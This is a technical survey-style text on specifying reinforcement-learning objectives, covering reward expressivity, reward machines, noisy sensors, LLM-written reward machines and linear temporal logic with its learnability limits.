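Some goals that break the axioms look less sensible on inspection. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is 3 times the variance, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1, so the agent should do that. This requires remembering the first reward, which violates the fifth axiom, but adding that reward to the state fixes the problem. The goal also violates independence, which memory doesn't fix. It ranks a certain total of 1 above a coin flip between 1 and 2, although the coin flip never turns out worse.

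### Seventeen ways to state an objective

A designer whose goal breaks the axioms can look for a more expressive way to specify it. Markov rewards can't express some tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or what the agent could do as opposed to what it does, an earlier result that Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) credit to Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways of writing an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for every pair of formalisms, in both directions.

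No function that scores trajectories and then averages the scores can express a threshold on the probability of success, and this includes every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Suppose Alice wants the robot to succeed with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above that it gets. If the only possible trajectories are success, which she scores a, and failure, which she scores b, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an average score of b + (a − b)p. This is a straight line in p, so if a is larger than b, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time always scores higher than one that succeeds 60% of the time, even though Alice considers them equally good. She needs a score that is flat below 0.5, jumps at 0.5, and is flat again above it. She can get this by averaging an ordinary reward first, then converting the average to 1 if it meets the threshold and 0 if it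 doesn't.

Two more results concern linear temporal logic (LTL), a language of formulas about sequences of events. An LTL formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's value is the probability that the formula is true. If the environment and policies are deterministic, each policy produces one trajectory and has a value of 0 or 1, so LTL can't rank three such policies in strict order. Alice might want to rank a short clean delivery above a long clean one, and both above trampling a plant. A Markov reward can easily express this ranking, but a single LTL formula can only sort the three into two groups.

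On the other hand, LTL can express all-or-nothing goals that rewards can't. Suppose a robot works forever under the formula "never step on a plant". If it never slips, its value is 1. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each step, it is certain to trample a plant eventually, so its value is 0. The same is true for any nonzero chance of slipping at each step, however small. Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, finite-state machines that decide which reward applies, can't reproduce this jump from 1 to 0, because a tiny change in the policy changes their discounted return only slightly. With a penalty of 1 for the first trampled plant and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot that slips once in 10,000 steps loses about 0.01 on average. The loss shrinks towards zero as slips become rarer, so a reward machine can't give all the robots that slip the same value and still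 rank them below the perfect one. The same holds for ordinary Markov rewards. The jump suits a strict safety rule, but it also means that a robot's value doesn't rise when it cuts its slips a hundredfold.

Subramani and colleagues found five formalisms that can each express something the other four can't: LTL, reward machines, the threshold approach in its general form, the long-run average of rewards, and rewards with an added term for how random the agent's choices are. The long-run average, for instance, ignores anything that happens only at the start, so a robot that broke one plant on its first day scores the same as one that never broke any.

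A few formalisms can express everything the practical ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those few is feasible to optimise in general. One of them combines many reward functions by an arbitrary rule, and to reach its full expressive power it needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. An office with 100 squares, where the robot either has coffee or doesn't, has 200 states. With four actions, that makes 200 × 4 × 200 = 160,000 reward functions.

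The study leaves open which of the formalisms an agent can learn from in practice. It also covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. For these policies, orderings based on how often the agent makes each transition come near the top of the hierarchy. Once policies can use memory, those orderings can no longer express everything that reward machines can, because two policies may make the same transitions equally often but in a different order. This matters because designers tend to want the richer formalisms for the tasks that need memory.

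### Whether one number is enough

The best-known defence of the single number is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. In their view, one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They see multi-objective learning, which gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, as a solution to special cases, and they prefer a general method that covers those too.

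In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse that argument. They consider a list of rewards to be the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They also point out that adding up objectives with fixed weights makes some compromises unreachable. Suppose a robot can bring 10 cups to one office and none to another, the reverse, or 4 to each. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the lopsided policies scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum will never choose the compromise.

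This objection applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers. Alice could have the robot count the cups each office gets and reward it at the end of the day with the smaller of the two totals. That reward is a single number, and it makes the compromise optimal. The compromise matters when both offices want coffee every day. If only long-run averages matter, a daily coin flip between the lopsided policies is better, because it gives each office an average of 5 cups a day instead of 4.

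Vamplew and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when someone changes the objectives' relative importance. An agent that has only ever seen the total has to learn again, because it has no separate estimate for each objective. They also argue that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, which operate on such different timescales that one signal couldn't combine them. That seems less convincing, because a reward can depend on how hungry the animal currently is. They further claim that building a general AI around a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. This claim is about what designers should do, and it could be right even if one number could express every goal.

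The two papers are partly about different questions. Maximising a single number might be enough to produce intelligence even if some goals can't be expressed as a single number. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the reward-is-enough hypothesis from Sutton's older hypothesis.

Defenders of the single number can also argue that goals that break the axioms are irrational, so being unable to express them is no loss. Subramani and colleagues write that if people's preferences ought to satisfy continuity and independence, there may be little to gain from any language richer than a score for each trajectory. Psychologists have found that people often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues respond that how people behave when pursuing a goal is separate from whether the goal is coherent.

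The reply works well against the variance penalty, which makes an agent reject a gamble that can't lose. It works less well against strict priorities or a maximum accident rate, which people adopt deliberately and defend when challenged. It doesn't apply to the fifth axiom at all, because someone who wants a plant watered exactly once is perfectly rational. A score for each whole history can express that wish, but a reward that depends only on the current step can't if the step's description leaves out whether the plant has already been watered.

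*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function and using goals and constraints to direct planning instead. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on large structured problems such as the video game Zelda. Its evidence is that nobody has found a way to break such a problem into parts when reward is sparse. That evidence concerns the difficulty of computing a solution and doesn't show that a reward for winning Zelda would express the wrong goal.

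Abel and Ho prefer to treat reward as one language among many. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. Its meaning is the ranking of policies that it helps to produce, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking express the same goal. Languages that can express the same goals may still differ in how easily an agent can plan with them. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists strict priorities and "good enough" goals as more expressive than Markov reward, but gives the computational properties of "good enough" goals as unknown. They also point to 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues in which an agent can pursue goals such as keeping its total reward within a set range, because its state includes a running total.

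## Tasks written as finite-state machines

A reward function can express a task such as watering a plant exactly once a round if the state records what the robot has already done. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, meaning a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them, that keeps this record of progress and determines the reward at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 and published a fuller journal article in 2022.

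### Fetch, then deliver

If the office robot's state is just the square it stands on, a Markov reward for reaching the desk must be the same with or without coffee, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the desk does best to go straight there without coffee. A policy that depends only on the square is also limited. In the corridor between the coffee maker and the desk, the robot should head for the coffee maker before it has coffee and for the desk afterwards, but such a policy gives the same move both times.

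A reward machine uses its own states to track whether the agent has coffee, so the designer can set many tasks in the same office without adding facts like "has coffee" to the description of the office by hand. The machine for the coffee task has two non-terminal states, "fetch" and "deliver".

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fetch | coffee | deliver | 0 |
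| fetch | plant | end | 0 |
| fetch | anything else | fetch | 0 |
| deliver | desk, no plant | end | 1 |
| deliver | plant | end | 0 |
| deliver | anything else | deliver | 0 |

The events come from a labelling function, which takes the old square, the action and the new square after each step and returns the set of named facts that are now true. The set is {coffee} on the coffee maker's square and empty on an ordinary corridor square. If the robot visits the desk first, the machine stays in fetch and gives no reward, but the same step onto the desk's square gives a reward of 1 after the robot has visited the coffee maker.

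A reward machine consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of final states (which may be empty), a function that gives the next state from the current one and the latest label, and a function that gives the reward. In a simple machine like this one, the reward function assigns a number to each machine state and label. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force the robot uses.

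The reward is Markov over pairs of a square and a machine state, because each pair contains everything that determines the next reward, which the square alone does not. The office has 108 squares and the machine has two working states, so there are 216 pairs, and any standard algorithm can learn a policy over them.

This machine discourages stepping on plants without assigning a penalty to it. Stepping on one ends the run with a return of 0, while a delivery that avoids them earns a positive return however long it takes. If movement is certain, the clear route is therefore optimal whatever the discount factor and the lengths of the routes. If movement is uncertain, the agent may still trade risk to the plants for speed. For example, at a discount factor of 0.95, an 8-step route with a 5% chance of stepping on a plant has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.95⁸, or 0.63, while a 12-step route with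 no such risk has a return of 0.95¹², or 0.54.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. For example, it can't check that a robot has visited one place exactly as often as another. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that make such tasks possible.

### Showing the machine to the learner

Most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box that returns a number at each step. Since a person wrote the function, Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They developed three methods that use this structure.

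Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) gets several lessons out of each step. Suppose an untrained robot wanders onto the desk's square without coffee. The machine is in fetch, so the robot gets 0 and makes no progress. But the table also gives the result of the same step in deliver, which is a reward of 1 and the end of the task. CRM passes both experiences to the learner. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the learner keeps an estimate q of the return for each square s, machine state u and action a. After a step it makes the adjustment

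q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)],

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the next square and machine state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. CRM makes one such adjustment for every machine state. If α is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0, the estimate for stepping onto the desk's square with coffee rises to 0.5 before the robot has ever found any coffee.

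Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof works because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves, so the imagined steps follow the same probabilities as the real ones. If a full cup slowed the robot down, the designer would have to include the cup in the state of the world as well.

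Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a separate policy, called an option, for each transition in the machine, with a bonus for causing that transition. A higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. If the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, the machine can allow either order, and the higher-level policy can learn to start with whichever is closer.

HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy because each option finishes its own stage as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee maker is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the desk, while another is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the desk. The option for fetching coffee goes to the nearer one, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 9. The higher-level policy can't correct this because it chooses whether to fetch coffee but not which coffee maker to use.

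Automated reward shaping derives extra rewards from the machine in the potential-based form, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It calculates the value each machine state would have if the agent could trigger any event at will. With a discount factor of 0.9, deliver has a value of 1 and fetch has a value of 0.9. The potential is the negative of that value, and 0 once the task ends. A step in which the machine stays in fetch therefore adds a reward of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, while a step in which it stays in deliver adds 0.1, which gives the robot a slight incentive to get the coffee.

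Even trampling a plant now earns a bonus, 0.9 in fetch and 1 in deliver, because the theorem requires the same potential for good and bad endings. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best. A robot that stays in fetch forever also collects a discounted total of 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so from the start of the task the shaping adds the same amount whatever the robot does. But an agent that has not yet learned the value of waiting may favor trampling plants for a while.

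### Results on grids and simulated robots

The baseline in the experiments was an ordinary learning algorithm that received the machine state but made no other use of the machine. All the methods therefore had the same memory, so the differences in their performance show the effect of using the machine's structure.

In the office, agents practised four tasks in rotation, including delivering coffee and patrolling four locations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM improved faster at first but stopped short of the optimum. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning and hurt HRM, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The gap between CRM and plain Q-learning was larger in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where rewards were so rare that Q-learning alone was hopeless. Tasks there included collecting iron and wood in either order and then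 building a bridge.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tested neural-network versions of the methods in environments with continuous positions and speeds. CRM did best when an agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, but reward shaping made every method worse when one agent learned all ten ball tasks.

In another test, a simulated running robot with six joints had 1,000 steps to go back and forth between two points as often as possible, earning a reward of 1,000 per lap. By the end of training, CRM averaged 9 laps and HRM about 6. The baseline did no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. CRM learned to brake before each turning point, whereas HRM ran at full speed until it reached the point, then overshot.

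A final task was designed to favour HRM. The same robot had to reach a distant location and received a reward of 1,000 only on arrival, but the machine changed state at four places along the way. HRM's options earned a bonus at each of these places, and HRM learned to arrive in under 90 steps. CRM learned to arrive in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. It replays each step in other machine states, which produces no new reward here unless the robot is already at the far end.

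CRM and HRM both need more computing per step than plain Q-learning. A run on the four office tasks took 2.9 seconds with Q-learning, 32 with CRM and 39 with HRM. The extra computing matters little if real experience is harder to get than computing time, as it is for a physical robot.

The researchers wrote all these machines themselves, so the experiments show how well agents learn from a correct machine. They don't test how often people write a correct one, or whether machines make designers more accurate, as Booth et al. and Rani et al. hoped. Toro Icarte et al. concede that a reward machine offers no general protection against a designer who forgets to penalise a side effect.

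### Sensors that make mistakes

All of these methods assume that the labelling function is never wrong, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call unrealistic for many real problems. Even a rare error matters, because most squares have nothing on them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both where there is coffee and where there isn't. Two of the office's 108 squares have coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, the probability that an alarm is correct is

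(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

After a false alarm, the machine moves to the "deliver" state, and the robot can collect the reward by reaching the desk with nothing. Over 15 steps on empty squares, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

An agent can keep a probability for every machine state, rather than trust each alarm, and use those probabilities as an input to its policy. After one alarm from this sensor, it would assign 65% to deliver and 35% to fetch. However, the calculation treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot bumps into a wall and stays on the same square while the sensor fires twice more, the probability of deliver rises to 88% and then 96%, although the robot has learned nothing. In the 2026 experiments, this made little difference.

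### Machines learned from traces

Software can also infer the machine from traces. Each trace records the sequence of labels from one run and whether the run succeeded, failed for good or stopped unfinished. Suppose "coffee, desk" succeeded and "desk" alone did not. A machine with only one working state would have to treat the desk the same way both times, so it can't fit both traces, and the software adds a second state. ISA, a method that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues published in 2021, looks for the smallest machine that fits every trace so far and searches again whenever a new run contradicts it. Someone still has to judge how each run ended, so the designer does that instead of drawing the machine.

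The smallest machine may omit part of the task. If the only way to the desk is through the coffee room, every robot that reaches the desk has already got coffee, so the learned machine will check only whether the robot reaches the desk. If a second door later lets robots bypass the coffee room, that machine will reward them for reaching the desk without coffee.

Sensor errors cause more trouble, since a machine that has to fit every trace must also account for the false alarms. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) proposed Prob-IRM, which can leave some traces unexplained. It samples several definite traces from each noisy one, drawing events according to their probabilities. It then looks for the machine that minimizes the sum of its size and the penalties for the traces it fails to fit. Traces that come up often carry larger penalties,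 so ignoring an isolated sensor error usually adds less to the total than accounting for it. When the agent's beliefs at the end of its runs disagree too much with the verdicts, Prob-IRM learns a new machine, and the agent starts learning its policy again from scratch.

In the 2024 tests, agents with learned machines mostly did about as well in the office as agents with hand-written ones, but they did worse on the harder tasks at the highest noise levels. Those tests added noise only to the sensors for the first event the task required. Parać and colleagues found that when all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, the method worked reliably only if at least about 75% of detections were correct.

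The 2026 version replaced tables of estimates with a neural network and added the world of moving balls. The tests compared Prob-IRM with ISA and Recurrent PPO, a neural network with its own memory but no finite-state machine. Between 80% and 100% of detections were correct.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, with or without mail | solved at every noise level | good only without noise | failed |
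| Four locations in order | solved at 90% and 100%, weaker at 80% | good only without noise | failed |
| Three balls | solved at every noise level | good only without noise | learned slowly |
| Four balls | solved at every noise level | failed even without noise | failed |

ISA failed with four balls partly because the test's training setup gave it many contradictory traces at once, so its search ran out of time. The noise levels are also lower than they sound. For 80% of coffee alarms to be correct in the 108-square office, the sensor has to be right on about 99.5% of steps, so the 99% sensor in the example would be too noisy to reach that level. As before, the main tests add noise only to the sensors for the first required event.

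The learned machine did better than the correct hand-written one in the coffee task when all three sensors were noisy. The hand-written machine covered the case where the robot finds coffee and the desk on the same square. Small uncertainties about both sensors could therefore add up over many steps to a belief that the task was finished, which ended the run early. The learned machine built up that belief more slowly.

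When a randomly drawn trace had an 80% chance of keeping each correct detection, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Even if the sensors fire at all the right places, such a trace keeps all five detections only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the software gets few clean examples of success.

### Machines written by a language model

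Language models can write a finite-state machine from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025), one model drafts the machine and another criticises it over several rounds, with a person stepping in if needed. The result includes the machine's states and rewards, a short Python function to detect each event, and a sentence for each state describing what to do. A language model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that the agent's policy takes as input. Similar instructions have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns about picking up a red key can help it pick up a blue one.

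For a game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a green square, GPT-4o wrote a finite-state machine that gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the square, and subtracts 0.2 for dropping the key. Agents with such machines came close to a perfect score on three harder games of this type. Ordinary deep Q-learning, a version with a bonus for exploring, and a language model that played the games directly all made no progress. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, agents with a machine consistently gathered wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without one made very little progress. On most robot-arm tasks, agents with a machine also succeeded more often than an agent rewarded only for finishing. Each result is an average of only three runs.

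When a single agent had to learn up to ten tasks at once, it kept a high success rate only if it had both the machine's rewards and the embeddings. One such agent also solved a new task made up of familiar steps, without further training.

Some of the machines needed human help. In one game, the model did not account for the agent being able to drop the key. In another, one of the three harder games, the model's rewards were too sparse until a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. For the robot arm, the first rewards led the agent to grasp the object and leave it there, so a person changed the reward values. The event detectors in the key games also read facts such as what the agent is carrying directly from the simulator, which a physical robot cannot do.

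Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their proof requires that no loop through the machine's states has a positive total reward, and that the final reward exceeds anything an unfinished run can collect. They write that all their machines meet these conditions, but the one they print for the robot arm does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then subtracts 0.4 for letting go and returns to the start, so each round adds 0.2. Fifteen rounds add up to 3.0 before discounting, while finishing the task yields 2.9. The environment adds its own reward for success, which may be enough to stop the arm from repeating this loop, but the machine has the same flaw as a bonus for every cup the office robot picks up.

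## Tasks written as temporal logic formulas

Someone still has to choose a reward machine's rewards, and the machine for the robot arm had a loophole because its rewards for grasping and letting go didn't balance. A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) contains no rewards. It specifies which events must happen, which must not, and in what order, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying computer systems, and reinforcement learning researchers later adopted it so that designers wouldn't have to balance rewards by hand.

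### Reading a formula

A formula combines basic facts, such as "coffee", with the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) and with operators that refer to time.

| Operator | Read as | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next a | a is true at the following step |
| F a | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
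| a U b | a until b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |

The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬plant.

In words, the robot must eventually reach the coffee maker, then reach the desk, and never step on a plant. The second F is inside the brackets, so it applies only from the moment the robot has coffee, and an earlier visit to the desk doesn't count. The formula F coffee ∧ F desk would accept the two visits in either order. As with reward machines, a labelling function determines which facts are true at each step, and its mistakes cause the same problems.

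Many standard test problems have very short formulas. Littman and colleagues write "keep the pole from falling" as G ¬fallen and "swing the pendulum up and keep it there" as F G up. Reversing the operators gives G F up, which only requires the pendulum to be up again and again, forever. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Pennsylvania research project summary, gives the cooking example "Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)". With this formula, the designer doesn't have to decide how much to penalize spills relative to the reward for cooking the pasta.

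LTL describes trajectories that never end, so G ¬plant forbids stepping on plants even after the delivery, whereas the reward machine for this task stopped at the desk. A designer who wants the ban to end with the delivery can write

¬plant U (coffee ∧ (¬plant U desk)).

### From a formula to a reward

Most learning algorithms need a reward, so researchers usually convert the formula into one. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Software translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and attaches rewards to the result. A standard algorithm then learns from those rewards.

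The automaton is usually a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences. Some of its states are accepting, and it accepts a trajectory that visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the coffee formula, the automaton has four states: fetch, deliver, done and failed. Getting the coffee moves it from fetch to deliver, and reaching the desk moves it from deliver to done. Stepping on a plant moves it from any of these three states to failed, which has no way out. Only done is accepting. If the robot delivers the coffee and never steps on a plant, the automaton stays in done forever and accepts the trajectory.

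Formulas such as F G up require the pendulum to stay up forever from some moment on, but no single moment shows that it will. One kind of Büchi automaton handles this with a jump that the agent can choose to make. Jumping amounts to predicting that the pendulum will now stay up, and the run fails if the pendulum falls afterwards.

As with reward machines, the agent learns over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, and the combined model is called the product MDP. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that, in practice, software never needs to build the product. It only tracks the automaton's current state and updates it after every step. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

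Discounting can make this reward favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula. In the earlier example, the robot chooses between an 8-step route with a 5% chance of stepping on a plant and a 12-step route with no such risk. The long route is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.95 for the short route. With a discount factor of 0.95, the rewards for staying in done forever are worth 20 on arrival. The short route is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.95⁸ × 20, or 12.6, and the long one 0.95¹² × 20, or 10.8, so the robot takes the short route.

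A remedy called eventual discounting applies the discount only at visits to accepting states. The short route then scores 19 and the long one 20, as the formula requires. But a robot that wanders around for 1,000 steps before delivering also scores 20. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they consider speed important in practice, and they accept that their agent may satisfy the formula slightly less often.

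Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine correctly expresses "eventually" in every environment. Suppose the robot can either take a shortcut or wait at a jammed door. The shortcut gets it to the desk at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it, while the door has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening at each step. Waiting succeeds with probability 1, so it is the better choice under the formula. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.99, waiting has an expected return of 0.09 and the shortcut 0.89. Waiting becomes optimal only if the discount factor is above about 0.9999, or above about 0.99999 if the door's chance of opening is 1 in 10,000.

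Several published methods guarantee the right policy once such a setting is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum works for simple "eventually" and "always" formulas. It fails for "infinitely often" because frequent visits raise the average, while rare visits satisfy the formula equally well as long as they never stop. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine written from that formula alone makes average reward produce the right policy in every environment.

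### Why no fixed amount of practice is enough

Even an agent that works with the formula directly faces a deeper problem. Suppose a robot presses a button that opens the way to its goal with probability p at each press. The chance that it gets through within n presses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each button press reaches the goal with some probability p above 0, the probability of reaching it within n presses approaches 1 as n grows, so "eventually goal" has probability 1. If p is exactly 0, the formula has probability 0. Suppose the robot has pressed the button 10,000 times without success. The button may be dead, or it may work once in a million presses, in which case there is a 99% chance that all 10,000 presses would fail. The robot can't tell these cases apart, although the formula's probability is 0 in one and 1 in the other. More practice doesn't remove the problem, because for any number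 of presses, there is a positive p so small that they would probably all fail.

With two such buttons, one working and one dead, the robot could alternate between them forever. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) rules this out by making the wrong choice irreversible. In its example, one button leads to the goal with probability p per press, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The environment has two versions, with the buttons swapped, and the robot isn't told which one it is in. Always pressing the right button succeeds with certainty, but a robot that has seen neither the goal nor the trap can only guess which button that is.

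After N practice presses, the robot has seen neither with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and its guess is then wrong at least half the time in one of the two versions. To keep the chance of learning a bad policy to δ or less, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The required number of presses is finite for each p, but no single number is enough for every p.

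The standard for success here is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires an algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ above 0 that the user chooses. The amount of practice it needs may grow with the number of states and actions and as ε and δ shrink, but it must not depend on unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Coffee now and at the next step" is therefore learnable, but "eventually coffee", "never a plant" and the full coffee formula are not. For each unlearnable formula, the proof relabels an environment like the one with two buttons so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the goal.

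Alur and colleagues independently proved a narrower result, that no PAC algorithm exists for formulas of the type "always stay safe". They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. With discounted rewards, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities causes only a small loss. A button that works once in a million presses is worth about 0.0001 at a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that mistakes it for one that never works loses very little reward. With LTL, the same mistake can mean the difference between certain success and certain failure. This jump also lets LTL express absolute prohibitions that discounted rewards can't, as the comparison of 17 formalisms showed.

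The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but it doesn't imply that agents will fail in a typical one. Yang and colleagues ran several existing LTL algorithms on the two-button problem, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms learned, but the amount of practice they needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Someone training a robot in a real building doesn't know p, so they can't tell from the amount of practice alone whether the policy is good.

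### Ways around the theorem

One reply is to change the logic so that the distant future counts for less. Littman and colleagues had already called LTL "too unforgiving" for learning in 2017, and they proposed geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which every temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at each step. "Always" comes true if nothing has gone wrong by the time it expires, and "eventually" fails if the event hasn't happened by then. If a robot has a chance p of slipping at each step, and "never step on a plant" has a chance e of expiring after each safe step, the formula comes true with probability

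(1 − p)e / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)).

With e at 1 in 1,000, this is 1 for a robot that never slips, 0.999 for one that slips once every million steps, 0.91 for once every 10,000 and 0.50 for once every 1,000. In plain LTL, all but the first would get 0. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general result for objectives without such jumps.

GLTL also solves the earlier problem in which no penalty for bad states worked. The formula "avoid bad states until the goal" fails at the first bad state, so an option that always passes through one has a value of zero. An option that only risks slipping into a bad state is therefore better, however likely that is.

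In GLTL, "always" and "eventually" lose their literal meaning, and the designer has to choose the expiry rate. The best rate can depend on the environment, even though Littman and colleagues present GLTL as a way to describe tasks independently of it. If the operator has a 5% chance of expiring at each step, the risky 8-step route succeeds with probability 0.63 and the clear 12-step route with probability 0.54, the same as their discounted returns. With a 1% chance, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.89, so the clear route is slightly better. The designer would need to know roughly how long the routes are, as with the plant penalty.

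Another reply is to set a deadline, such as "deliver the coffee within 100 steps". Formulas with deadlines are learnable under the theorem. They are long in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms, but researchers have designed languages that state them briefly. A formula with a deadline doesn't cover what happens afterwards, and the deadline can be too tight. If the robot has 10 steps and the only clear route takes 12, every policy fails whether or not it avoids the plants, so the formula gives the robot no reason to avoid them.

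A designer can also assume more about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that comes with a guarantee if the user declares the smallest nonzero transition probability. Suppose every possible transition has at least a 1 in 100 chance of happening. If a button does nothing in 459 presses, the robot can conclude that the button is dead with less than a 1% risk of being wrong. But the user has to know the smallest probability in an environment the agent is supposed to discover, and the guarantee no longer holds if the declared figure is too high.

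Finally, an algorithm can return the best policy it finds within a time limit, along with a bound on how far that policy is from optimal. This bound may be 1, which means that the policy could be as bad as possible.

### One policy for many formulas

The methods above train an agent on one formula. Because formulas have a fixed grammar, a program can generate any number of them. This has encouraged researchers to train a single policy that takes a formula as input and follows formulas it was not trained on.

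*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the formula as the agent completes parts of it, a procedure called progression. When the agent picks up coffee, F(coffee ∧ F desk) becomes F desk, and when it reaches the desk, F desk becomes "true". The policy takes as input an observation of the environment and the remaining formula, which a neural network encodes as a tree of operators. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the remaining formula contains everything the agent needs to remember about the past.

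This reward works only for formulas that a finite run can show to be true. The coffee formula with G ¬plant doesn't qualify, because the robot could still step on a plant at any time after the delivery. The robot would never receive the 1, so it would do just as well by standing still. The version with "until" avoids this problem.

Vaezipoor and colleagues designed their method so that the agent considers more than the next step of its task. In their example, an agent chooses between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. Both rooms contain a blue square, but the red square is in one room and the green square is in the other. An agent told to go to blue and then red must choose the room with the red square from the start. An agent that considers only the next subgoal, blue, succeeds half the time.

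Jackermeier and Abate's method, DeepLTL, works with the Büchi automaton instead of the formula's text. A search finds every path through the automaton that leads to an accepting state and back to it. Each path becomes a list of stages, each with facts to bring about and facts to avoid. For the coffee formula, the list is "reach coffee, avoid plants", then "reach the desk, avoid plants", then "avoid plants" forever. The policy takes the whole list as input, so it can plan ahead. When there are several paths, the agent follows the one with the highest future return, as estimated by its learned value function. For example, if the task is to reach green or yellow and never touch blue, the agent can choose yellow when blue surrounds the way to green. Because the lists can contain loops, the method also handles tasks that never end.

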